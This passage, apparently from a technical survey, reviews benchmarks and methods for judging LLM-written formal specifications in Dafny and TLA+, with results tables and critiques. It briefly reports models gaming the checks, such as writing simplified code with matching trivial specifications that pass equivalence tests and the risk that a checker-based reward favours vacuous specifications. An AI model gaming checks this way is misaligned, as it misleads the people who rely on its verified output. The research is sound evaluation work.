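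Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, and the adequacy verdict matched theirs on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that exclude valid inputs. This fault affects the verdict only through the rejection score, which counts a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition admits its input. The evaluator can also underrate a specification because it cannot express changes made inside an array and ignores integer overflow. Undecided tests don't count, but a specification with no decided tests is treated as inadequate in the totals, so hard proofs can still lower a model's result.

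When coding agents could see these scores while they worked, they wrote better specifications, judged on tests they had not seen:

| Agent (October 2026) | Benchmark | Adequate, without scores | Adequate, with scores | Verified, without scores | Verified, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, gpt-6.1-sol | SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| Codex, gpt-6.1-sol | FormalBench sample | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
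| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | FormalBench sample | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |

All the gains in adequacy except the last are statistically significant. Claude Code verified far fewer programs when it had the scores, probably because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls. A benchmark that counted only verified programs would have recorded this as a decline.

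### One output for every input

A symbolic test covers one input at a time. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, ask Dafny to cover all inputs with what they call the equivalence score. The code must verify against its specification, and the specification must in turn determine what the code returns. For the largest-element function with B as its postcondition, the second check looks like this:

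```
method Check(a: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  var m: int := *;
  assume forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m;
  var value := Largest(a);
  assert value == m;
}
```

The star gives m an arbitrary value, and the next line assumes that this value satisfies B. Dafny then has to prove that `Largest` returns the same value. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the called method's specification, not its code, so the proof can succeed only if B allows at most one output for each list. B allows both 5 and 6 for [2,5,3], so the check fails. C passes in principle, because two elements that are each at least as large as the other must be equal.

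Zeng and colleagues applied the check to three earlier Dafny datasets:

| Dataset | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | 76.22% |
| CloverBench | 61.29% |
| DafnyBench | 43.09% |

They see a serious quality problem in these figures. DafnyBench's low score is the least surprising, since its makers never checked how strong the postconditions were. CloverBench's low score is harder to explain, because its makers wrote each specification to allow exactly one output.

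This may be partly because strong specifications can fail the check. Silva and colleagues ran it on 587 specifications that they had certified as allowing one output per input, and only 453 passed. In one case, a method returns a new array holding the square of each element. Dafny could not establish that the arbitrary array in the check existed before the call, so it lost the assumptions about the array's contents and the proof failed. The percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds on the share of programs whose specifications fix the output. It is unknown how much higher the true shares are for CloverBench and DafnyBench.

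### DafnyCert: evidence in both directions

Silva and colleagues' DafnyCert produces a certificate for either verdict, which is evidence that anyone can recheck with Dafny. To show that a specification is strong, it calls the method twice on the same input and has Dafny prove that the results are equal. This uses the same logic as Zeng and colleagues' check but avoids the problem with arbitrary arrays.

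If that proof fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence of weakness:

1. It makes small changes to the program and keeps the versions that still verify against the original specification.
2. It runs the original and the changed versions on generated inputs that satisfy the precondition.
3. If two verified programs return different outputs for the same input, it saves both programs and the input.

Adding `m := m + 1` at the end of the largest-element program is enough to show that B is weak. Both versions verify against B, but on [2,5,3] the original returns 5 and the modified version returns 6. This result requires only two successful proofs and one run, so it does not depend on a solver failing to find a proof.

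DafnyCert automatically settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods from Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. Silva and colleagues completed four certificates by hand, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. Using a model here is safe because a separate program checks every certificate. Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak.

Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. One of these was for a problem that asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passed verification. The correct answer is 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

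VeriEquivBench's "strong" and "weak" labels turned out to record how a model had produced each specification. Those labelled strong came straight from the English description, while those labelled weak came from a later step that also had to produce verified code. Silva and colleagues looked at ten specifications that were labelled weak but allowed only one output. For five of them, the counterpart labelled strong had no postcondition.

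### Tasks with several right answers

Suppose the task is to return any position of a largest element. On [3,1,3], positions 0 and 2 are both correct, so a good postcondition must allow both. Methods that check for a single allowed output will penalize the postcondition for this. The table uses 0 as the recorded output.

| Method | Treatment of the correct postcondition on [3,1,3] |
|---|---|
| Lahiri | loses credit if the random change turns 0 into 2 |
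| Bakšys and colleagues | `OnlyOutput` is false; `AcceptsWrong` counts against it if the model picks 2 |
| *Spec-Harness* | loses credit, because adding 2 to the output is one of the standard changes |
| Zeng and colleagues | fails |
| Silva and colleagues | certified weak, since programs that return the first and the last position both verify |

Lahiri considered a uniqueness test but rejected it because a task can have more than one correct output. For example, a task that asks for the elements common to two arrays may accept either [4,5] or [5,4]. He also objected that the test gives no credit to a nearly complete specification. Randomly changing individual outputs causes fewer problems, since most changes produce an output that is wrong.

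Silva and colleagues state that their labels describe only the specification, not its fit to the task. A certificate of weakness shows a fault only if the task has a single right answer, and some of the 252 relabelled specifications may belong to tasks that allow several.

Checking that a specification allows only one output is still a good way to find omissions in tasks with one correct answer. Feng and colleagues use random testing for this in LeetProof. For the problem of deciding whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted one, a draft specification set conditions for returning `true` but none for returning `false`. Random testing showed that the specification always allowed `false`.

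### A specification can match the wrong code

A specification that allows only one output may allow the wrong one. If a model answers the largest-element task with the program `m := 0` and the postcondition `m == 0`, the two match and pass both Zeng and colleagues' check and DafnyCert's. Silva and colleagues found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that allowed only one output, which did not match the English description.

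Models that write both the code and the specification can exploit this. Zeng and colleagues gave three 2025 models newly composed algorithm problems, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence score, 2.65%, but many of the solutions counted in that score used simplified code that did not do what the problem asked. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no solution that also matched the problem description, although it had solved 75.81% of CloverBench.

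### Clover: agreement between code, description and annotations

Catching this fault requires a comparison with the English description. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a program's code, English description and annotations (its precondition and postcondition) agree. For every link except code to annotations, GPT-4 recreates one of the three from another, and the new version must match the original. To test the link from annotations to code, for example, GPT-4 sees only the annotations and writes a new program, which must give the same outputs as the original on five inputs. Ordinary verification checks the code against the annotations. A program passes only if every check succeeds.

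The dataset has 60 textbook programs, each with faulty variants. The table shows the results of the six checks on the correct programs and on the variants where only the annotations were weakened. Each check had ten tries and passed if any of them succeeded.

| Check | Method of comparison | Correct programs passed | Weakened annotations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets annotations | Dafny proof | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
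| Annotations → code | five inputs | 57 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Description → annotations | Dafny proof | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Annotations → description | GPT-4 compares the texts | 60 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Description → code | five inputs | 56 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Code → description | GPT-4 compares the texts | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

All six checks together accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the faulty variants. The check mainly responsible for rejecting weakened annotations had GPT-4 write new annotations from the description and required Dafny to prove them equivalent to the originals. In effect, the model wrote its own reference specification, and the other checks helped guard against errors in that reference or in the description.

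Recreating the code from the annotations is a poor test of a specification's strength because the model can fill in what the annotations leave out. Given only B, a model may well guess that the program should return the maximum and write the correct code, even though B also allows a larger value.

Clover could accept a wrong specification if the model misreads the description and repeats the misreading when it recreates the specification. The faulty variants do not test this, because their errors were introduced deliberately. A second experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote code and annotations for each description up to 20 times, comes closer. Clover accepted at least one correct answer for 39 of the 60 programs and no incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but textbook tasks leave little room for misreading.

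Clover excludes tasks like "return any position of a largest element" because its checks rely on each input having a single correct output. When Sun and colleagues tried it on 50 programs from another dataset, two were out of scope for this reason and 15 because they needed helper functions. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33, all of them correct, and rejected nine, six of which contained errors.

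### When two agents read the same text

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested how often two agents give a text the same formal meaning when each reads it independently. The texts were the entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as a minimum age or a maximum body-mass index. One agent wrote the requirements as a Dafny predicate. The other wrote a method to decide whether a patient qualifies, without seeing the first agent's thresholds. Dafny then tried to prove that the method always agreed with the predicate.

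In an earlier version, both agents received the same list of requirements, already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs verified on the first attempt. Agreement fell sharply once each agent had to read the text itself. The percentages exclude documents for which an agent produced no usable output.

| Specification by | Code by | Agreed | One missed a requirement | Contradicted each other |
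|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

Agreement was lower for longer specifications. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, it was 78.6% for texts with one to three conditions and 15.4% for those with eight or more.

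Some of this disagreement comes from the experiment's design. The first agent had instructions to read the text literally, while the second had to infer what the trial's designers intended. That may be why the newest pair contradicted each other most often, since models that follow instructions closely would disagree more. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much a formal specification can depend on the reading instructions than of how reliably a model reads.

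Agreement between the agents can also be uninformative. In one case, the second agent found no thresholds in the text and called the first agent's predicate, which made the proof trivial. In another, the agents agreed on requirements that no patient could meet. Maji had no expert answers for comparison, so the remaining agreements may also include mistakes that both agents made.

### Model judges

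Researchers can also use a language model to judge whether a specification is correct. Sun and colleagues ask GPT-4 whether two descriptions state exactly the same behaviour. Zeng and colleagues have Grok 4 translate the specification into English, then ask Claude Sonnet 4 whether the translation matches the original task. In ATLAS and LeetProof, the judge reviews drafts, so its mistakes affect the next revision but do not directly decide a score.

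*SWE-Proof* (2026) uses an audit panel to grade specifications for fixes to real Python software. Its instructions to the agent require preconditions that admit every input the corrected code handles and postconditions that are true of the intended behaviour. The agent must also check whether an incorrect program could still verify and, if so, strengthen the specification. These requirements are sensible, but for the last one the agent has to think of an incorrect program itself, because none is supplied.

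Judges tend to miss what a specification leaves out. In Clover, GPT-4's comparison of the texts caught only 13 of 60 weakened sets of annotations. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 often overlooked missing or added information unless the two descriptions contradicted each other. The ten tries made this worse, because one mistaken "yes" was enough to accept the annotations. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications that it had written itself. Human reviewers make the same mistake, and labelled some weak Dafny-Synthesis specifications as strong.

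A prover can refute some incorrect specifications that a judge approves. Given a correct input and output, it tries to prove the negation of the specification for those values. Suppose a judge approves candidate D. For the input [3,1,3] and the correct output 3, D requires 3 to occur exactly once. A prover can show that this is false, which refutes D. No correct example can refute B, because B accepts every correct output. To show that B is too weak, someone has to supply a wrong output, such as 6, and prove that B accepts it.

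## Benchmarks for specifications of whole systems

The specification of a whole system, such as a cluster of database servers, describes the sequences of states the system may go through. A postcondition is not enough because it applies when a function finishes, and the cluster is meant to run indefinitely. The cluster's processes also act at the same time, so a bug may appear only when their steps happen in a particular order.

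### A lock for two processes

Engineers at companies such as Amazon and Microsoft write these specifications in a language called TLA+. A TLA+ specification lists the system's variables, gives their starting values and defines the actions that can change them. Here is a lock that two processes share:

```
VARIABLES lock, pc

Init == /\ lock = FALSE
        /\ pc = [p \in {1,2} |-> "idle"]

Take(p) == /\ pc[p] = "idle"
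           /\ lock = FALSE
           /\ lock' = TRUE
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "holding"]

Release(p) == /\ pc[p] = "holding"
              /\ lock' = FALSE
              /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![p] = "idle"]

Next == \E p \in {1,2} : Take(p) \/ Release(p)

MutualExclusion == ~(pc[1] = "holding" /\ pc[2] = "holding")
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `lock'` is the value of `lock` after the step. TLC, the most widely used checking tool, is a model checker that starts from `Init`, tries every possible action, and repeats this from each new state it reaches. This lock has three reachable states: neither process holds it, process 1 does, or process 2 does. `MutualExclusion` is an invariant because it is true in all three.

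If checking whether the lock is free and taking it were separate actions, both processes could see a free lock before either took it, and both would end up holding it. TLC would report that sequence of steps.

Mutual exclusion is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a process releasing a lock it holds. Liveness usually depends on fairness assumptions, because TLA+ otherwise allows a process to stop forever. TLC can search only a limited number of states, so its user fixes the number of processes and the range of values in advance.

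### How SysMoBench scores a specification

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tests whether language models can write TLA+ specifications from the source code of eleven systems. Four are parts of Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust. Another four are distributed systems, including the Etcd and Redis implementations of Raft, a protocol that servers use to elect a leader and keep identical logs. The PGo compiler generated the other three. Each system has between 175 and 5,360 lines of code, and each task lists the actions the specification should include and the details it should leave out.

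The benchmark has four levels:

1. **Syntax.** The TLA+ parser must accept the file. A file that fails can still earn up to 50% for actions that parse on their own.
2. **Runtime.** TLC explores the specification without checking any properties. The score is the share of actions that TLC reaches without an error.
3. **Conformance.** The real system logs its steps as it runs, and TLC checks whether the specification allows the same steps. The score is the share of the code's logged actions that occur in these runs without a mismatch.
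4. **Invariants.** TLC checks safety and liveness properties that experts wrote for the system, one at a time. The score is the share that hold.

Only a file that parses goes on to the runtime check, and only one that runs without errors goes on to the last two levels.

A generated specification may use different names from the code, so a language model matches the specification's variables and actions to those in the logs and fills in templates for the invariants. Cheng and colleagues inspected the matches and found them correct. They also made ten variants of two specifications known to be correct by changing the names and level of detail, and all ten got full marks. This shows that the scoring accepts correct specifications, but it doesn't show whether incorrect ones would lose marks.

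Conformance and invariants detect opposite errors, as four specifications of the lock show:

| Specification | A run in which process 1 holds the lock, then process 2 | Mutual exclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Take` as above | allowed | holds | right |
| `Take` without `lock = FALSE` | allowed | violated | too weak |
| Only process 1 can take the lock | not allowed | holds | too strong |
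| Neither process can take the lock | not allowed | holds | too strong |

### Scores in 2025

Cheng and colleagues ran each model five times per system, with up to three rounds of error messages, and scored the best specification. The table compares a spinlock, a simple lock that waiting processes keep trying to acquire, with Etcd.

| Model (mid-2025) | System | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
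|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | spinlock | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | spinlock | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | spinlock | 100% | 100% | 80% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | spinlock | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Etcd | 100% | 25% | 7.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | Etcd | 47.9% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Etcd | 50% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Etcd | 50% | – | – | – |

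A syntax score of 50% means that every action parsed on its own but the whole file did not. Three of the Etcd results are therefore weak evidence of whether the model understood Etcd. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often wrote ∀ where TLA+ requires `\A`. Familiarity with the notation matters a great deal. When Cheng and colleagues asked for the spinlock in two less common languages, Alloy and PAT, only one of the eight combinations of model and language produced a specification that parsed, and it failed at runtime.

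An agent that translates the code statement by statement did better on Etcd, scoring 15.4% on conformance and 92.3% on invariants with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that saw only logs of the system's runs never produced a specification that passed the runtime check. No agent produced a passing specification for ZooKeeper's leader election, the largest system.

### Objections and the 2026 rerun

Demirbas (2026), in a review also titled *SysMoBench*, praised the benchmark but questioned its conformance score, because a line-by-line copy of the code can match the logs more easily than a good specification, which leaves out steps that do not matter. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a specification less detailed than the logs may fail. Demirbas also pointed out that the model does not have to make some of the hardest decisions, because the benchmark lists what to include and supplies the invariants.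 Five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election. Demirbas asked for results from newer models.

*Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* (SIGOPS, May 2026) reports the benchmark team's rerun on 11 models with a changed conformance test. The test now splits each recorded run into single steps and uses TLC to check whether the specification's action can turn the state before each step into the state after it. This gives a pass rate for each action, but the specification still has to match the logged steps, so the objection about abstraction remains.

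The models' syntax was nearly perfect, but on average they scored only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. Many specifications described the textbook protocol instead of the actual code. In ZooKeeper's elections, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each peer, but a specification by Claude Sonnet also kept the old votes. It also blocked messages from a newer election round, whereas the server updates its own round number and then processes the message.

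The SysMoBench leaderboard data shows higher scores:

| Model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92.4% | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 66.7% | 85.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 77.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 36.4% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Specula, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

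The data file is undated and still labels its numbers as placeholders, although several match the SIGOPS article. In it, the 11 models without Specula average about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. Repairs probably explain most of the difference. According to SysMoBench's *Usage*, an agent makes limited edits to specifications that fail the first two levels so that the later levels can be scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 25% overall on Redis Raft in the article and 75% on the leaderboard.

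The benchmark's own team built Specula, an agent that, according to its documentation, alternates between comparing its specification with recorded runs and model-checking it. The benchmark uses the same kinds of check, so full marks are weaker evidence of a faithful specification than they would be for a system that could not run those checks. Full marks also mean that the benchmark cannot measure further progress by such agents.

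### From English to TLA+

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, gave models English descriptions instead of code. They collected 205 specifications from a public set of TLA+ examples and used the comments as the descriptions. Of the 31 they set aside for testing, five lacked comments or a TLC configuration file, which left 26. They ran 25 open models once on each task with each of four prompting strategies:

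| Strategy | What the model received | Parsed | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | three worked examples and the description | 26.6% | 0% |
| Progressive | the same, with guidance on each part of a specification | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| Fill in the middle | the first and last 30% of the reference specification | 14.2% | 0% |
| Half completion | the first half of the reference, with its comments | 12.2% | 0% |

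Bisharat and colleagues count a specification as semantically correct if it passes TLC, and they conclude that models learn the form of TLA+ without its meaning. The zero pass rates under those three strategies are poor evidence for this, because by their own analysis at least 97% of the TLC failures there came from problems with the test set-up, such as modules that TLC could not find. With progressive prompting, where such problems were rare, 56 of the 162 files that parsed (about a third) passed TLC. Of the 122 TLC failures they analysed there, 110 were due to invalid configuration files. These prevented TLC from running the check, so the failures don't show that the specifications described the wrong behaviour.

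Passing TLC is also weak evidence that a specification describes the intended system. TLC checks only the properties listed in its configuration file, and the study did not test whether the specification's behaviour matched the English description. For example, a specification of a lock that neither process can take would pass if the file listed only mutual exclusion.

The study also tested five commercial models, using only few-shot prompting. GPT-5 did best, with all 26 files parsing and seven passing TLC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 24 files that parsed and three that passed. These are 2025 models, and the set-up problems may have lowered their scores too.

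According to AI4FM's *New Paper*, the same group has since trained TLA-Prover, a 20-billion-parameter model, using TLC's verdict as the reward. This carries the risk that Tan found with Dafny, because a specification that does almost nothing can easily pass a checker.

### Specifications that do too little

Cheng and colleagues found that the generated specifications violated 8.3% of safety properties and 41.9% of liveness properties, a difference they attribute to weak reasoning about time. Overly restrictive specifications may also partly explain it. A specification that allows fewer behaviours has fewer ways to violate a safety property, and one that allows no steps at all is vacuous. A specification that gets stuck will therefore tend to satisfy safety properties and violate liveness properties. For Etcd, they found that most liveness violations came from logical errors that stopped progress.

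The paper's example Etcd specification, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote with the translation agent, contains such an error. In the action that answers a request for votes, one line adds the reply to the set of messages and keeps the request, while another requires the request to be gone. No next state satisfies both lines, so no server ever answers and no leader is ever elected. The property that each election period has at most one leader then holds trivially.

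High invariant scores should therefore be read alongside conformance scores. With all four models, the translation agent scored 100% on invariants but 0% on conformance for a distributed queue generated by PGo.

### What recorded runs and small bounds miss

Conformance scores cover only the behaviour in the logs. Two processes that take ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 ways, and a recorded run shows one of them. If process 2 never took the lock during the recorded runs, a specification in which only process 1 can take it would pass. In the rerun, the logs for one Asterinas lock contained no instance of one of its actions, so the specification of that action could not be checked.

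Model checking explores many more schedules, but only for small systems. In SysMoBench, the language model writes the TLC configuration, and the prompt asks for two or three servers. Suppose a specification makes a candidate the leader once it has two votes, however many servers there are. Two candidates cannot both win with three servers, because two votes are a majority. They could both win with four, but TLC would never try that case. Experts who reviewed the generated specifications found a few that used fixed values where they should have used parameters.

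### Bugs copied from the code

A faithful specification of faulty code contains the same faults, which model checking can expose when the invariants come from another source. Cheng and colleagues gave their agents older versions of the systems without hints about known bugs, and model checking reproduced five of those bugs. In one version of an Asterinas lock, a process that failed to take the lock could release it while another process still held it.

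Such bugs create a conflict between the benchmark's last two levels. A faithful specification of that lock violates mutual exclusion and loses marks on invariants, while a specification of how the lock should work may lose marks on conformance. A violated invariant can also mean that the specification is wrong rather than the code. Specula checks for this by writing a test that tries to reproduce the bug in the real system.

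If the model also writes the invariants, it may treat a bug as intended behaviour, as it can when it infers a postcondition from code, but it can also catch a bug. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a developer describes a tool that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write both a specification and a safety invariant from recorded runs of a small Etcd program alone. Model checking then found a violation that matched an open Etcd bug report. The report was filed in April 2026, after the model's training cutoff, so the model could not have remembered it. One success does not show how often self-written invariants would miss a bug.
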